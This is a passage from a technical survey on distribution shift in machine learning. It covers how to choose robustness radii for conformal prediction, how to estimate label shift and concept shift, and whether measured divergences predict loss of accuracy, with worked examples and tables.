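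The regression can give the wrong direction when these conditions fail in simple ways. If the noise is large at both ends of a direction and small in the middle, the scores have no linear trend, so chance determines the fitted direction. The worst direction can also depend on the threshold. For example, moderate errors may be most common among older patients, while very large errors occur mainly among patients with a rare disease. Cauchois and colleagues concede that such strong assumptions conflict with their aim of guarantees that hold for any distribution, but still think it worthwhile to look for uneven coverage within a dataset.

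### Why the radius is not an estimated divergence

The radius from these procedures is much smaller than the shifts used to find it, and it does not estimate the divergence between the test and training data. Restricting the inputs to a region that holds a third of the data makes the density ratio 3 inside the region and 0 outside, which gives a KL divergence of log 3, or 1.10 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of 2. But for a target of 95 per cent, the resulting chi-squared radius cannot exceed 0.068, apart from rounding in small samples.

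A region with a third of the data can have at most three times the overall failure rate. If a threshold fails to cover 1.67 per cent of all validation points and all these failures fall in one third of the data, the failure rate there is 5 per cent. The procedures therefore never need a threshold above the 98.3 per cent quantile, which corresponds to a radius of 0.068. If the failures are spread evenly over the data, the ordinary threshold is sufficient and the radius is close to zero.

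The user's choice of δ sets the upper limit. The table shows the limits for a target of 95 per cent.

| Smallest region (δ) | KL of the restriction | Chi-squared of the restriction | Highest quantile level | Largest chi-squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 | 97.5% | 0.026 |
| 1/3 | 1.10 | 2 | 98.3% | 0.068 |
| 1/10 | 2.30 | 9 | 99.5% | 0.41 |
| 1/100 | 4.61 | 99 | 99.95% | 4.9 |

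The data don't determine the right δ. Changing it from 1/3 to 1/10 can make the radius six times as large on the same validation data. The radius measures how unevenly the model's failures are distributed, on a scale that depends on δ.

With δ = 1/3, the threshold protects against large covariate shifts that restrict the inputs to one of the protected regions or a mixture of them, and against any shift within the radius, which is at most 0.068. Many plausible shifts are of neither kind. For example, if an input has a standard normal distribution and its mean rises by 1, the chi-squared divergence is 1.72, far outside the radius. The shift is also not a mixture of slabs that each contain a third of the data, because it puts too much weight on extreme values. The threshold protects against concept shifts only within the radius, because restricting the inputs to a region leaves the distribution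 of Y given X unchanged.

### Experiments

Cauchois and colleagues first tested the sampling procedure on simulated data with ten independent standard normal inputs and a response equal to a linear function of them plus noise. They made the predictor progressively worse by rotating its coefficients away from the true ones. In the test data, they raised the mean of one input by 2, a shift of 2 nats in KL and about 54 in chi-squared. Half of the test points then had a value above 2 for this input, compared with 2.3 per cent of the validation points. The smallest allowed region was a third of the data.

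When the predictor was correct, its errors were only noise, so their distribution stayed the same despite the large shift in the inputs. Ordinary conformal prediction and the robust method both kept 95 per cent coverage. The robust method's intervals were slightly larger because some slabs have lower coverage than others by chance, which raises the threshold. As the predictor got worse, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell substantially, while the robust method kept 95 per cent coverage over a fairly wide range of errors. The theory did not guarantee this, because the shift was larger than any that could come from restricting the data to a third.

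The second experiment returned to the nine regression datasets from the public UCI repository, where reweighting the test inputs had lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction. The researchers fixed the radius at 0.01 instead of estimating it. This was roughly the median chi-squared divergence across datasets and strengths of reweighting. The experiment therefore tests robust conformal prediction when the typical size of the shift is known, but not the procedures for choosing a radius.

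Average coverage stayed above 95 per cent in five datasets where the ordinary method had not achieved this. The reported divergences were 0.02 to 0.05 in four of them and 3.65 in the fifth, on aircraft wing noise. *Robust Validation* is inconsistent about the factor of one half, so these values and the radius may have to be doubled. Without doubling, a radius of 0.01 guarantees only 63 per cent coverage at a divergence of 3.65. The shift in the fifth dataset must therefore have changed the inputs much more than the model's errors. Four further datasets had higher divergences than expected, and Cauchois and colleagues mention continued coverage for only one of them.

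The third experiment used all three procedures on new test sets for image benchmarks. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in 10 classes, and its new test set has 2,000 images. The new MNIST set has 50,000 handwritten digits. For ImageNet, the researchers used the new test set in which every image had a selection frequency above 0.7. They trained a standard neural network on 70 per cent of each original dataset, used the rest for validation, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The regions were half-spaces instead of slabs.

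Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88 per cent of cases instead of 95 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and 80 per cent instead of 90 on the new ImageNet images. All three procedures gave higher coverage on every dataset, and their prediction sets were not much larger than the ordinary ones.

### What the agreement of the three procedures shows

The three procedures have similar coverage on the new test sets. Cauchois and colleagues call this notable because each procedure assumes some structure in the shift that these test sets probably do not have. For example, the new CIFAR-10 images were not created by moving the old ones in one direction. The similar coverage suggests that the choice between sampling, regression and classification matters little for such test sets.

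However, some agreement is built into the method. Any radius above zero raises the threshold, and a higher threshold can only increase coverage. The three procedures also have the same upper limit on the quantile if they use the same δ. With δ = 1/3 and a target of 95 per cent, all three quantiles must fall between 95 and 98.3 per cent, whatever direction the procedures find. The experiments do not include a simple alternative, such as always using the 98 per cent quantile, so it is unclear how much the search for a harmful direction contributed.

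The agreement also does not show that the radius matched the shift. The fall in coverage implies that the chi-squared divergence was at least (0.95 − 0.88)²/(0.95 × 0.05), or 0.10, for CIFAR-10 and at least 0.11 for ImageNet. If δ was 1/3 in the CIFAR-10 experiment, as it was in the simulation, the radius was at most 0.068, which is smaller than the true divergence. Any success in reaching the target would then have depended on the shift being less harmful than the worst case.

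All three new test sets are also attempts to reproduce existing datasets, so they provide little evidence about how much shift to expect from a new hospital, a new camera or a change in how people assign labels.

Aolaritei and colleagues could have tested the procedures independently, but they tuned the chi-squared radius by trial because they considered the procedures computationally complex and their assumptions restrictive. Cauchois and colleagues themselves describe the right level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring open question.

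### Learning from past sites and years

Many datasets come from several hospitals, cameras or years, and the differences between these sources are real shifts. These shifts can include changes in Y given X, which the artificial regions leave out. Cauchois and colleagues mention time as a natural direction to protect. If v measures the date, each slab is a period, and the method finds the period with the worst coverage.

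A simpler approach is to calculate a separate threshold for each past source and use the highest. Suppose the highest threshold covers 95 per cent of cases in the worst year and 97 per cent of all validation cases. Coverage is then at least 95 per cent in every past year and in any mixture of them. The formula gives a chi-squared radius of 0.02²/(0.97 × 0.03), or about 0.014, so historical data can provide a radius just as slabs can.

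*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) applies the same idea to each label separately and does not use a radius. It trains one classifier on data from all sources. For each source and label, it then calculates the score cut-off that keeps a chosen share of the cases with that label. The prediction set for a new case includes a label if the classifier's score for that label exceeds the cut-off from at least one source. If the cut-offs for pneumonia are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9 at three hospitals, the set includes pneumonia whenever its score exceeds 0.4. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the union of the sources' prediction sets as a baseline for its method, in simulations where three sources share a distribution of inputs but differ in the distribution of labels given the inputs.

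A new source may still be worse than all the past ones. If past and future hospitals are independent draws from one population of hospitals, the next one is equally likely to have any rank among them. With ten past hospitals, the chance that the next one needs a higher threshold than all the others is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. It takes 19 past hospitals to reduce this chance to 5 per cent, however many patients each has. The argument is weaker when the sources are successive years, because a steady trend makes the next year likely to be the most extreme so far.

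The model should also not be trained on the source used as an example of a shift. A classifier trained on data from all hospitals will probably do better at those hospitals than at a new one. A more realistic test leaves one hospital out of training, measures the threshold needed there, and repeats this for each hospital. If the sources are years instead of hospitals, one can train on the earlier years and validate on the next.

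Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, protect against future sources that are not mixtures of past ones but lie within a chosen divergence ρ of some mixture. They require a threshold's lowest coverage among the past sources to reach the higher quantile level that robust conformal prediction prescribes for ρ. Suppose a threshold of 3 covers 99, 98 and 95 per cent of cases at three hospitals, and a threshold of 4 covers 99.6, 99 and 97 per cent. For a target of 95 per cent, a threshold of 3 is enough if ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.01 in chi-squared divergence, the required level is 96.8 per cent, so the threshold must be 4.

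Zou and Liu explain why they do not pool all the sources and draw one ball around the pool. If a source makes up a share λ of the pooled data, they calculate its KL divergence from the pool as log(1/λ), which is 2.3 nats for each of ten equally large hospitals. With a KL radius that large, the threshold would have to be so high that fewer than one validation case in 10^21 exceeds it. But the formula is exact only if the sources do not overlap. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and if all ten hospitals had the same distribution, each one's divergence from the pool would be zero. The objection to pooling is therefore strongest when the sources are very different.

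The guarantee also requires a lot of data because it allows for sampling error in all the sources at once. With ten sources and a 95 per cent target, the formula requires about 2,000 validation cases from each source, even if ρ is zero. Using the highest of ten ordinary conformal thresholds requires only 19 cases from each source, but it protects only against mixtures of the past sources.

Past sources do not determine ρ either. Zou and Liu tested their method only in simulations, where it maintained coverage after ordinary conformal prediction had failed. They say they did not use real datasets because they did not know how to set ρ for them. They consider this acceptable because theories of adversarial robustness and distributionally robust optimisation also give guarantees for a radius without providing a way to choose it.

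Applications often treat the radius as an assumption. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which predicts whether a running system will meet its requirements, assumes a known bound on the f-divergence between the training and test trajectories. Choosing a very large bound to be safe can make the predictions useless because, according to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), large shifts can make the robust prediction regions infinite.

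Once unlabelled test inputs arrive, one can assume less, because the combined method of Ai and Ren requires a radius only for changes in Y given X.

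## What can be estimated when the type of shift is unknown?

Unlabelled test data show how far the inputs have shifted but not whether the labels still depend on them in the same way. These data give a lower bound on the joint shift of inputs and labels. A more precise estimate requires either some test labels or an assumption about the type of shift.

### One sample, three explanations

Suppose that in the training data, the label Y is 1 in half of cases, and a yes-or-no input X equals Y in 80 per cent of cases. In a large unlabelled test sample, X is 1 in 62 per cent of cases, up from 50 per cent in training. The table gives three explanations for this change, with the KL divergences in nats.

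| Explanation | Test cases with Y = 1 | KL for X | KL for Y given X | Joint KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 57.2% | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Label shift | 70% | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.082 |
| X has shifted and its link with Y has reversed | 42.8% | 0.029 | 0.832 | 0.861 |

Under covariate shift, Y is still 1 in 80 per cent of cases with X = 1 and in 20 per cent of the others, so Y is 1 in 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2, or 57.2 per cent, of all cases. Under label shift, X is still 1 in 80 per cent of cases with Y = 1 and in 20 per cent of the others, so Y must be 1 in 70 per cent of all cases for X to be 1 in the observed 62 per cent. In the last row, X equals Y in only 20 per cent of cases. The distribution of X is the same under all three explanations, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them, even though the largest joint shift is 30 times the smallest.

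The KL divergence between the joint training and test distributions is the sum of KL(X), the shift in the inputs, and KL(Y|X), the shift in the labels given the inputs, by the chain rule. KL(Y|X) is never negative, so KL(X) is a lower bound on the joint shift, and we can estimate it without labels. Under covariate shift, KL(Y|X) is zero and the joint shift equals KL(X), so no higher lower bound is valid without further assumptions. The same holds for every other f-divergence, by the data-processing inequality.

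There is no matching upper bound, because the labels in Q can change without its inputs changing. If a label has probability ε under P at some input and probability 1 under Q, the KL divergence between the two label distributions at that input is log(1/ε), which is infinite if ε is zero. In the example, ε is never below 0.2, so KL(Y|X) cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats. But this limit depends only on the training data, so it would be the same for any test sample.

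Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, likewise notes that the joint density ratio r(x, y) cannot be determined from labelled training data and unlabelled test data without prior knowledge. The three radius procedures of Cauchois and colleagues use no test data, so agreement among them cannot reveal the type of shift either.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out a label shift. In the example, the share of inputs with X = 1 must lie between 20 and 80 per cent under a label shift, so a share of 90 per cent would rule one out. Unlabelled data can never rule out a covariate shift if all the test inputs also occur in training, because any distribution of those inputs is compatible with the old distribution of Y given X.

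### Estimating a label shift from a confusion matrix

Under label shift, the only unknowns are the shares of the labels in the test data. Black box shift estimation (BBSE) estimates them with an ordinary classifier trained on P. Validation data give the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each label for inputs with each true label. These rates stay the same under label shift because the distribution of X given Y does not change. The share of test inputs that the classifier labels i is therefore the sum, over all true labels j, of the rate at which it labels inputs from j as i, multiplied by the unknown share of j. With k labels, this gives k linear equations for k unknown shares.

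In the example, the classifier predicts that Y equals X. It assigns label 1 to 80 per cent of cases with Y = 1, to 20 per cent of cases with Y = 0, and to 62 per cent of the test inputs. The estimated share of Y = 1 is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70, which gives a KL divergence of 0.082 nats.

The method fails if the test data contain a label that was absent from training. It also requires the input distributions of the labels to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, different label shares could produce the same input distribution. The classifier must preserve this independence so that the equations have a single solution.

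Even when they do, a weak classifier magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 test inputs, the standard error of the 62 per cent is 1.5 percentage points. Dividing it by 0.80 − 0.20 gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the label share. If the classifier's rates were 55 and 45 per cent, the standard error would be about 16 points. Uncertainty in the confusion matrix adds to these errors.

Maximum likelihood uses the predicted probabilities instead of the predicted labels. It chooses the label shares that make the observed test inputs most likely. A common algorithm starts from the training shares, averages the predicted probabilities over the test inputs, and takes the averages as new shares. It then uses Bayes' theorem to adjust the probabilities to the new shares and repeats. In the example, it gives 57.2 per cent after one round, 61.7 after two and 64.6 after three, and converges to 70.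 The first round gives the answer for a covariate shift, because such a shift leaves Y given X unchanged and the probabilities need no adjustment.

Chow proves that another estimator, SELSE, has the smallest possible variance in large samples within a family that includes nearly all existing methods. SELSE's advantage over other methods was largest when test points far outnumbered training points.

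Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, studies contamination, where some test cases fit none of the known labels. Earlier theory covered only a specific kind of contamination. Lecestre proves that the share of such cases limits how much they can affect the maximum likelihood estimate, whatever they look like. The guarantee weakens as the labels become harder to tell apart, as measured by the smallest total variation between any mixture of some labels' input distributions and any mixture of the rest. This is 0.6 in the example. If 5 per cent of the test cases belonged to neither label and all had X = 1, the share of X = 1 would rise to 63.9 per cent and the estimate would rise from 70 to 73 per cent.

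This robustness does not help when the assumed type of shift is wrong. If the link between X and Y has reversed, the estimate is still 70 per cent, but the true share is 42.8 per cent.

### When a few features change along with the label

Chen, Zaharia and Zou propose a weaker assumption, sparse joint shift, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. The joint distribution of the label and at most m features may change, but the distribution of the other features given the label and those m features stays the same. For example, a company's customers may become more likely to leave in some states and less likely in others, while the leavers and stayers within each state look the same as before. Label shift is the case where m = 0, and a covariate shift driven by at most m features is also a sparse joint shift.

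If we knew that state was the feature that had changed, we could treat each state as a separate label shift problem. SEES must also find which features changed. For discrete data, it tries every set of m features. For each set, it looks for weights that depend only on those features and the label and make the weighted training data resemble the unlabelled test data. It then picks the set that gives the closest match. A version for continuous features fits the weights as a sum of fixed functions, with a penalty that favours using few features. The weights estimate the joint density ratio r(x, y), so the average of r log r over the training data estimates the joint KL divergence.

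This works only if the unchanged features still distinguish the labels. More precisely, after we set aside the features that truly changed and any other candidate set of m features, the distributions of the remaining features for the different labels must be linearly independent. The condition fails if more than half of the features may have changed. In the opening example, X is the only feature, so if it may change along with Y, no feature remains from which to estimate the change.

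In a test with COVID-19 data, the researchers raised the share of positive cases from 40 to 80 per cent among older people and to 50 per cent among younger ones. The accuracy of a model for predicting test results changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES identified age as the feature that had changed and estimated the change in accuracy at 16.7 points. BBSE, which assumes a label shift, estimated it at 26.3 points, and KLIEP, which assumes a covariate shift, estimated it at 1.6.

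That shift satisfied the assumption by construction. Chen and colleagues also used three datasets with real differences between states or years. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
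| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The continuous version had the smallest error on all three. These figures are only indirect evidence about the size of the shift, because very different density ratios can imply the same accuracy. In simulations, the error often grew as more features changed, and BBSE was slightly better when the shift was purely a label shift.

### Concept shift where the inputs do not overlap

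Concept shift has no clear definition for test inputs that never occur in training. If a model learned only from adults and the test data include children, P does not determine how likely a child is to be ill. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the average of such a probability over Q is arbitrary. A model of Y given X will still return a number for a child, but this number depends on how the model extrapolates.

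The DataShifts algorithm instead compares each test input with training inputs near it. It uses optimal transport, which pairs the probability mass of P with that of Q so that the average distance between paired points is as small as possible. The entropic version adds a penalty, β times the KL divergence between this pairing and a random one. The penalty spreads each point's mass over several points in the other distribution and makes the best pairing unique. The covariate shift is the smallest possible sum of the average distance and the penalty.

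The concept shift is the average Wasserstein distance, over the paired inputs, between the distribution of Y at the training input under P and the distribution of Y at the test input under Q. A 15-year-old in the test data would mostly be compared with the youngest adults in the training data.

In the opening example, if β is tiny, the best pairing moves 12 per cent of the mass from X = 0 to X = 1 and leaves the rest in place, so the covariate shift is 0.12. For a yes-or-no label, the Wasserstein distance is the difference in the probability that Y is 1. The last column gives what the DataShifts estimator would return with unlimited labelled data.

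| Explanation | KL for Y given X | New concept shift | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Covariate shift | 0 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Label shift | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| X has shifted and its link with Y has reversed | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Under a pure covariate shift, the new measure of concept shift is 0.07 even though Y given X has not changed. This is because 12 per cent of the mass is paired with a different X, where the probability of Y = 1 is 0.8 instead of 0.2. The new measure therefore separates the two types of shift less cleanly than the chain rule for KL does where the inputs overlap.

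The estimator also overestimates the shift because it compares individual labels instead of distributions. In the example, two cases with the same X have different labels 32 per cent of the time, even without any shift. Chen and Xia acknowledge this bias and prove that it is zero when the input determines the label, and otherwise at most the sum of two terms, one for each distribution. Each term is the square root of the smallest mean squared error that any predictor could achieve on that distribution. In the example without a shift, this limit is 0.8.

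The covariate shift is also easy to overestimate, because in high dimensions two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. DataShifts splits each sample in half, measures the squared distances between training and test halves, and subtracts the squared distances between halves of the same sample. In a simulation with 70-dimensional normal distributions, the estimate stayed close to the true distance.

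Chen and Xia prove that for both estimators, the probability of a given error falls exponentially with the sample size, apart from the bias in the concept estimate. Both theorems apply only above some unspecified sample size. The two guarantees never hold for the same setting, because the covariate shift theorem assumes β = 0 and the concept shift theorem assumes β > 0.

The two shifts can also be used to calculate an upper bound on the model's test error. The bound equals the training error plus each shift times a constant that describes how sharply the loss or the model's predictions can change. In one experiment, Chen and Xia trained a network on 60 enzyme families to predict how mutations affect the temperature at which an enzyme loses its structure, and tested it on 120 others. The bounds were mostly just above the actual errors. Chen and Xia attribute the poor predictions to a large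 concept shift, but noisy labels would also raise their estimate of that shift. On two image datasets, the bound followed the test error as training progressed, although it was looser on the more complex dataset.

DataShifts works even when the inputs from P and Q don't overlap, but it needs labels from both, so it can't be used when test labels are missing.

### Which types of shift occur in practice?

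In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced WhyShift, a benchmark of differences between places and years in five tabular datasets. For each pair of training and test data, they split the model's loss of accuracy between concept shift and covariate shift. They reweight both datasets to a common distribution of inputs, concentrated where P and Q overlap. Any difference in the model's accuracy between the two reweighted datasets must come from concept shift, and they count the rest of the loss as covariate shift.

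Concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2 per cent of the 169 pairs with an accuracy loss of more than 8 percentage points. The figure in the paper's introduction is 80 per cent. The table shows cases selected as illustrations.

| Training and test data | Prediction task | Loss of accuracy, in points | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Bogotá | taxi trips | 16.1 | 100% |
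| California to Puerto Rico | income | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | residential mobility | 8.3 | 82% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California to Oregon | traffic accidents | 21.6 | 60% |
| 2010 to 2017 | public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
| Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | income | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last case by resampling, to get an example dominated by covariate shift. They suspect that concept shifts are common in tabular data because important variables are missing. For instance, the same education and occupation may bring a different income in Puerto Rico because of economic conditions the data do not record. They expect fewer concept shifts in image and text data, because an image or a text usually contains most of the information needed to label it.

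These percentages measure lost accuracy rather than divergence, so a large covariate shift that hardly affects the model adds almost nothing to them. Considering only pairs with a large loss may also favour concept shift. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that concept shifts are the most common. Distributionally robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model and its settings affected performance more than the radius did.

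### Predicting a conditional shift from a covariate shift

If concept shifts are common, an analyst without test labels needs a way to judge their size. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) look for one using two projects that repeated the same psychology experiments across sites, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, P and Q, they tried to predict the result at Q from all the data at P and only the participants' characteristics at Q, such as age, gender and education.

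Prediction intervals that adjusted for these characteristics, assuming a covariate shift, contained the result at Q less often than the intended 95 per cent, and sometimes less often than intervals that assumed no shift.

Jin and colleagues then compared the sizes of the two shifts, using standardised differences in means instead of divergences. For the covariate shift, they divided the change in each characteristic's mean by that characteristic's standard deviation at P, and took the root mean square over all characteristics. For the conditional shift, they divided the change in the result that the characteristics do not explain by the standard deviation of the unexplained part at P. Across hypotheses and regions, the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift, and tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger.

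This suggests a simple prediction interval, which is the result adjusted for the characteristics, plus or minus the covariate shift times the standard deviation of the unexplained part. The interval reached 95 per cent coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals based on a KL radius also did, but they were much wider, even though the researchers had set the radius with data that would not be available in practice.

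They explain the pattern with a model in which many small, unrelated influences make each type of participant slightly more or less common. These random changes affect observed and unobserved characteristics about equally. Treatment assignment does not change, so the shift leaves some of the variation in the results unaffected, which makes the standardised conditional shift smaller. But the model alone does not guarantee 95 per cent coverage. If both shifts have the same typical size, a normally distributed conditional shift stays within the covariate shift about 68 per cent of the time when there are many characteristics, and 50 per cent when there is only one. The high coverage is therefore mainly an empirical finding about these two projects.

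The rule can fail, as the opening example shows. The mean of X rises by 0.12, or 0.24 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of Y given X is 0.4. The interval for the share of Y = 1 is therefore 57.2 ± 9.6 per cent, or about 48 to 67 per cent. It contains neither the 70 per cent under label shift nor the 42.8 per cent after a reversal. Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings where researchers try to keep conditions the same and deviations arise by accident. They warn against using the rule when, for example, one study recruits students and the other only middle-aged people.

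Their finding that conditional shifts are usually smaller can be consistent with WhyShift because the two studies measure different things. Suppose participants' characteristics explain 4 per cent of the variance in an outcome. A shift of one standard deviation in the explained part then moves the average outcome by 0.2 of the outcome's standard deviation, while the same relative shift in the unexplained part moves it by 0.98. A conditional shift can therefore be the smaller of the two in standardised terms and still cause most of the change in the result.

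### How many test labels does it take?

A few test labels can answer questions that unlimited unlabelled data cannot. In the opening example, suppose we label four random test cases and conclude that the link has reversed if X equals Y in at most one of them. This rule gives a false alarm 2.7 per cent of the time under covariate shift, and detects a real reversal 82 per cent of the time.

Smaller changes take more labels. Let κ be KL(Y|X), and suppose we know both the old distribution of Y given X and the possible new one. We can then add up the log ratios of the two probabilities for the observed labels. After n labels, the sum averages nκ if the change has occurred and, for small changes, about −nκ if it has not, with a standard deviation of about √(2nκ) in both cases. For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the two averages must be 2.49 standard deviations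 apart, which requires

n ≈ 3.1/κ.

Telling the label shift from the covariate shift in the example, where κ is 0.053, therefore takes about 58 labels.

In practice, the new distribution is unknown, so a test has to allow for many possible changes. The table also gives the approximate number of labels needed for a standard likelihood-ratio test with 10 or 100 free parameters, assuming the parameters can represent the change.

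| KL for Y given X | Known change | 10 parameters | 100 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 81 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 310 | 810 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,100 | 8,100 | 20,000 |

All these figures assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the test data and that we know the old distribution of Y given X exactly. If our model of that distribution is off by as much as the shift we want to detect, false alarms will be common.

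No number of labels is enough to detect every conditional shift of a given size. Suppose X is continuous. Under P, Y is a fair coin toss, and under Q, a fixed but completely irregular rule determines Y from X. KL(Y|X) is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the test labels look like coin tosses unless the same input appears twice. Any required sample size therefore depends on an assumption about how smoothly the labels vary with the inputs.

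Measuring the size κ of a conditional shift takes more labels than detecting the shift. Even if we know the log ratio at every point, estimating κ with a standard error of 20 per cent of its value takes about 50/κ labels, or 5,000 for a shift of 0.01 nats. When the ratio is unknown, Maia Polo and colleagues' DetectShift procedure must learn it from the same labels. The estimate is an average over inputs, so it is only a rough guide to the radius in Ai and Ren's method.

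Spreading the labels evenly may waste many of them if the change affects only some inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore look for regions where models fitted to P and to Q disagree most. When they compared California with Puerto Rico, the region consisted of college-educated people in business and educational jobs, and they simulated collecting 250 labels from it. Finding the region already required labelled data from Puerto Rico. Labels from such a region also overstate the average conditional shift unless the analyst combines them with labels from elsewhere and weights each group by its share of the test data.

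## Does a larger measured shift mean a larger loss of accuracy?

A divergence between P and Q limits how much a model's average loss can change, but it does not determine the change. A small shift can multiply a model's errors even when a much larger one leaves its accuracy unchanged.

### What a divergence guarantees

If a loss L is between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, its average cannot change by more than the total variation between P and Q. The change in average loss from P to Q is the average under P of (r − 1)·L, where r is the density ratio of Q to P for pairs (x, y). This average is largest when L is 1 wherever r exceeds 1 and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the probability Q gives to the region where r exceeds 1 minus the probability P gives to it, which is the total variation.

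KL gives a weaker limit. Recording only whether each example falls in the region whose probability differs most between the two distributions cannot increase KL, by the data-processing inequality. For two outcomes, KL is at least twice the squared difference in probability. The difference for this region is the total variation, so total variation is at most √(KL/2), which is Pinsker's inequality.

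The limit from chi-squared also depends on the model. Since r − 1 averages zero under P, subtracting the average loss from L leaves the average of (r − 1)·L unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the change to

√(chi-squared × variance of the loss under P),

the same expression that gave the worst-case coverage of a prediction set within a given radius.

Suppose a model misclassifies 5 per cent of cases from P, so the variance of its loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Suppose also that P and Q differ as much as two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and m. The table gives the largest rise in the model's error rate that each divergence allows, in percentage points.

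| m | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 38.3 | 50.0 | 28.6 |
| 3 | 86.6 | no limit | no limit |

These limits require the divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. In the earlier example with a yes-or-no input, the KL divergence for the inputs alone was 0.029 nats, which would limit the change in error to 12 points. A model that predicts Y = X has an error rate of 20 per cent in training and after the covariate shift or the label shift, but 80 per cent if the link between X and Y reverses. The joint divergence for the reversal is 0.861 nats, which gives a limit of 66 points, above the actual rise of 60.

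Accuracy can stay the same however large the divergence between the training and test data. Suppose a model reads medical scans, and 2 per cent of the scans in its training data are blurred. It misreads half of the blurred scans and 1 per cent of the others, so its overall error rate is 2.0 per cent. Suppose every test scan comes from one scanner that produced only one in a thousand training scans, but the scans are otherwise the same. The KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the error rate does not change. If instead the share of blurred scans rises to 12 per cent, the KL divergence is only 0.12 nats, but the error rate more than triples to 6.9 per cent.

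### Detecting a shift and judging its harm

Tests for a shift have the same limitation. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ten ways and compared methods for detecting the change. The best method overall compared the class probabilities that an ordinary label classifier gave to the original and altered images. Averaged over all the shifts, it detected a change in 47 per cent of trials with 100 test images and 79 per cent with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart detected a change in 21 per cent and 67 per cent of trials, respectively.

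How easily a test detects a shift does not show how harmful the shift is. Given 100 images, the best method always detected a test set that contained only one class and some distorted images. It detected adversarial images, altered slightly to cause errors, in only 43 per cent of trials.

Some shifts that the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, the training images showed objects from one range of angles and the test images showed them from the opposite range. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues even found a shift in the original division of MNIST into training and test images, which many people had assumed was random. The handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set. This shift did not harm accuracy either.

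To judge whether a shift harms accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues label the images that a classifier most confidently identifies as test data rather than training data, and check the model's accuracy on those. They report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. But because these are the most unusual images, the result can exaggerate the harm. If the model fails on a defect that affects 5 per cent of the test images, its accuracy on the selected images could be zero, although the defect lowers overall accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

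### Distances and confidence as predictors

A distance could still be useful if it usually rises when accuracy falls. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* with twelve image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They blurred or otherwise corrupted images and fitted regressions that predict the loss of accuracy from a distance between the original and corrupted images. They applied these regressions to six natural shifts, including new photographs, video frames and sketches.

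Predicting no loss of accuracy was off by an average of 23 percentage points on the natural shifts. Two distances, one of them the proxy A-distance, are based on a classifier that separates the old images from the new, and neither predicted the loss significantly better. Using maximum mean discrepancy reduced the average error to 10 points.

The model's average confidence, meaning the average probability it gives to its chosen label, predicted accuracy slightly better without any regression. If a classifier is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so accuracy can be predicted from unlabelled test images. But this prediction is usually too high, because classifiers tend to become more overconfident after a shift.

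Guillory and colleagues predict accuracy on new images from the difference of confidences, the fall in average confidence from the original images to the new ones. Suppose a model has 76 per cent accuracy and 80 per cent average confidence on the original images, and 60 per cent average confidence on the new ones. Taking average confidence as the estimate gives an accuracy of 60 per cent, while subtracting the 20-point fall in confidence from the original accuracy gives 56 per cent. If accuracy falls by 1.2 points for each point of confidence lost under artificial corruptions, a regression fitted to those corruptions predicts 52 per cent.

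The table gives the average error in percentage points. The adversarial images are unaltered photographs that someone selected because they fool ImageNet classifiers.

| Prediction | Natural shifts | New artificial corruptions | Adversarial selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of accuracy | 23 | 33 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 7.6 | 47.6 |
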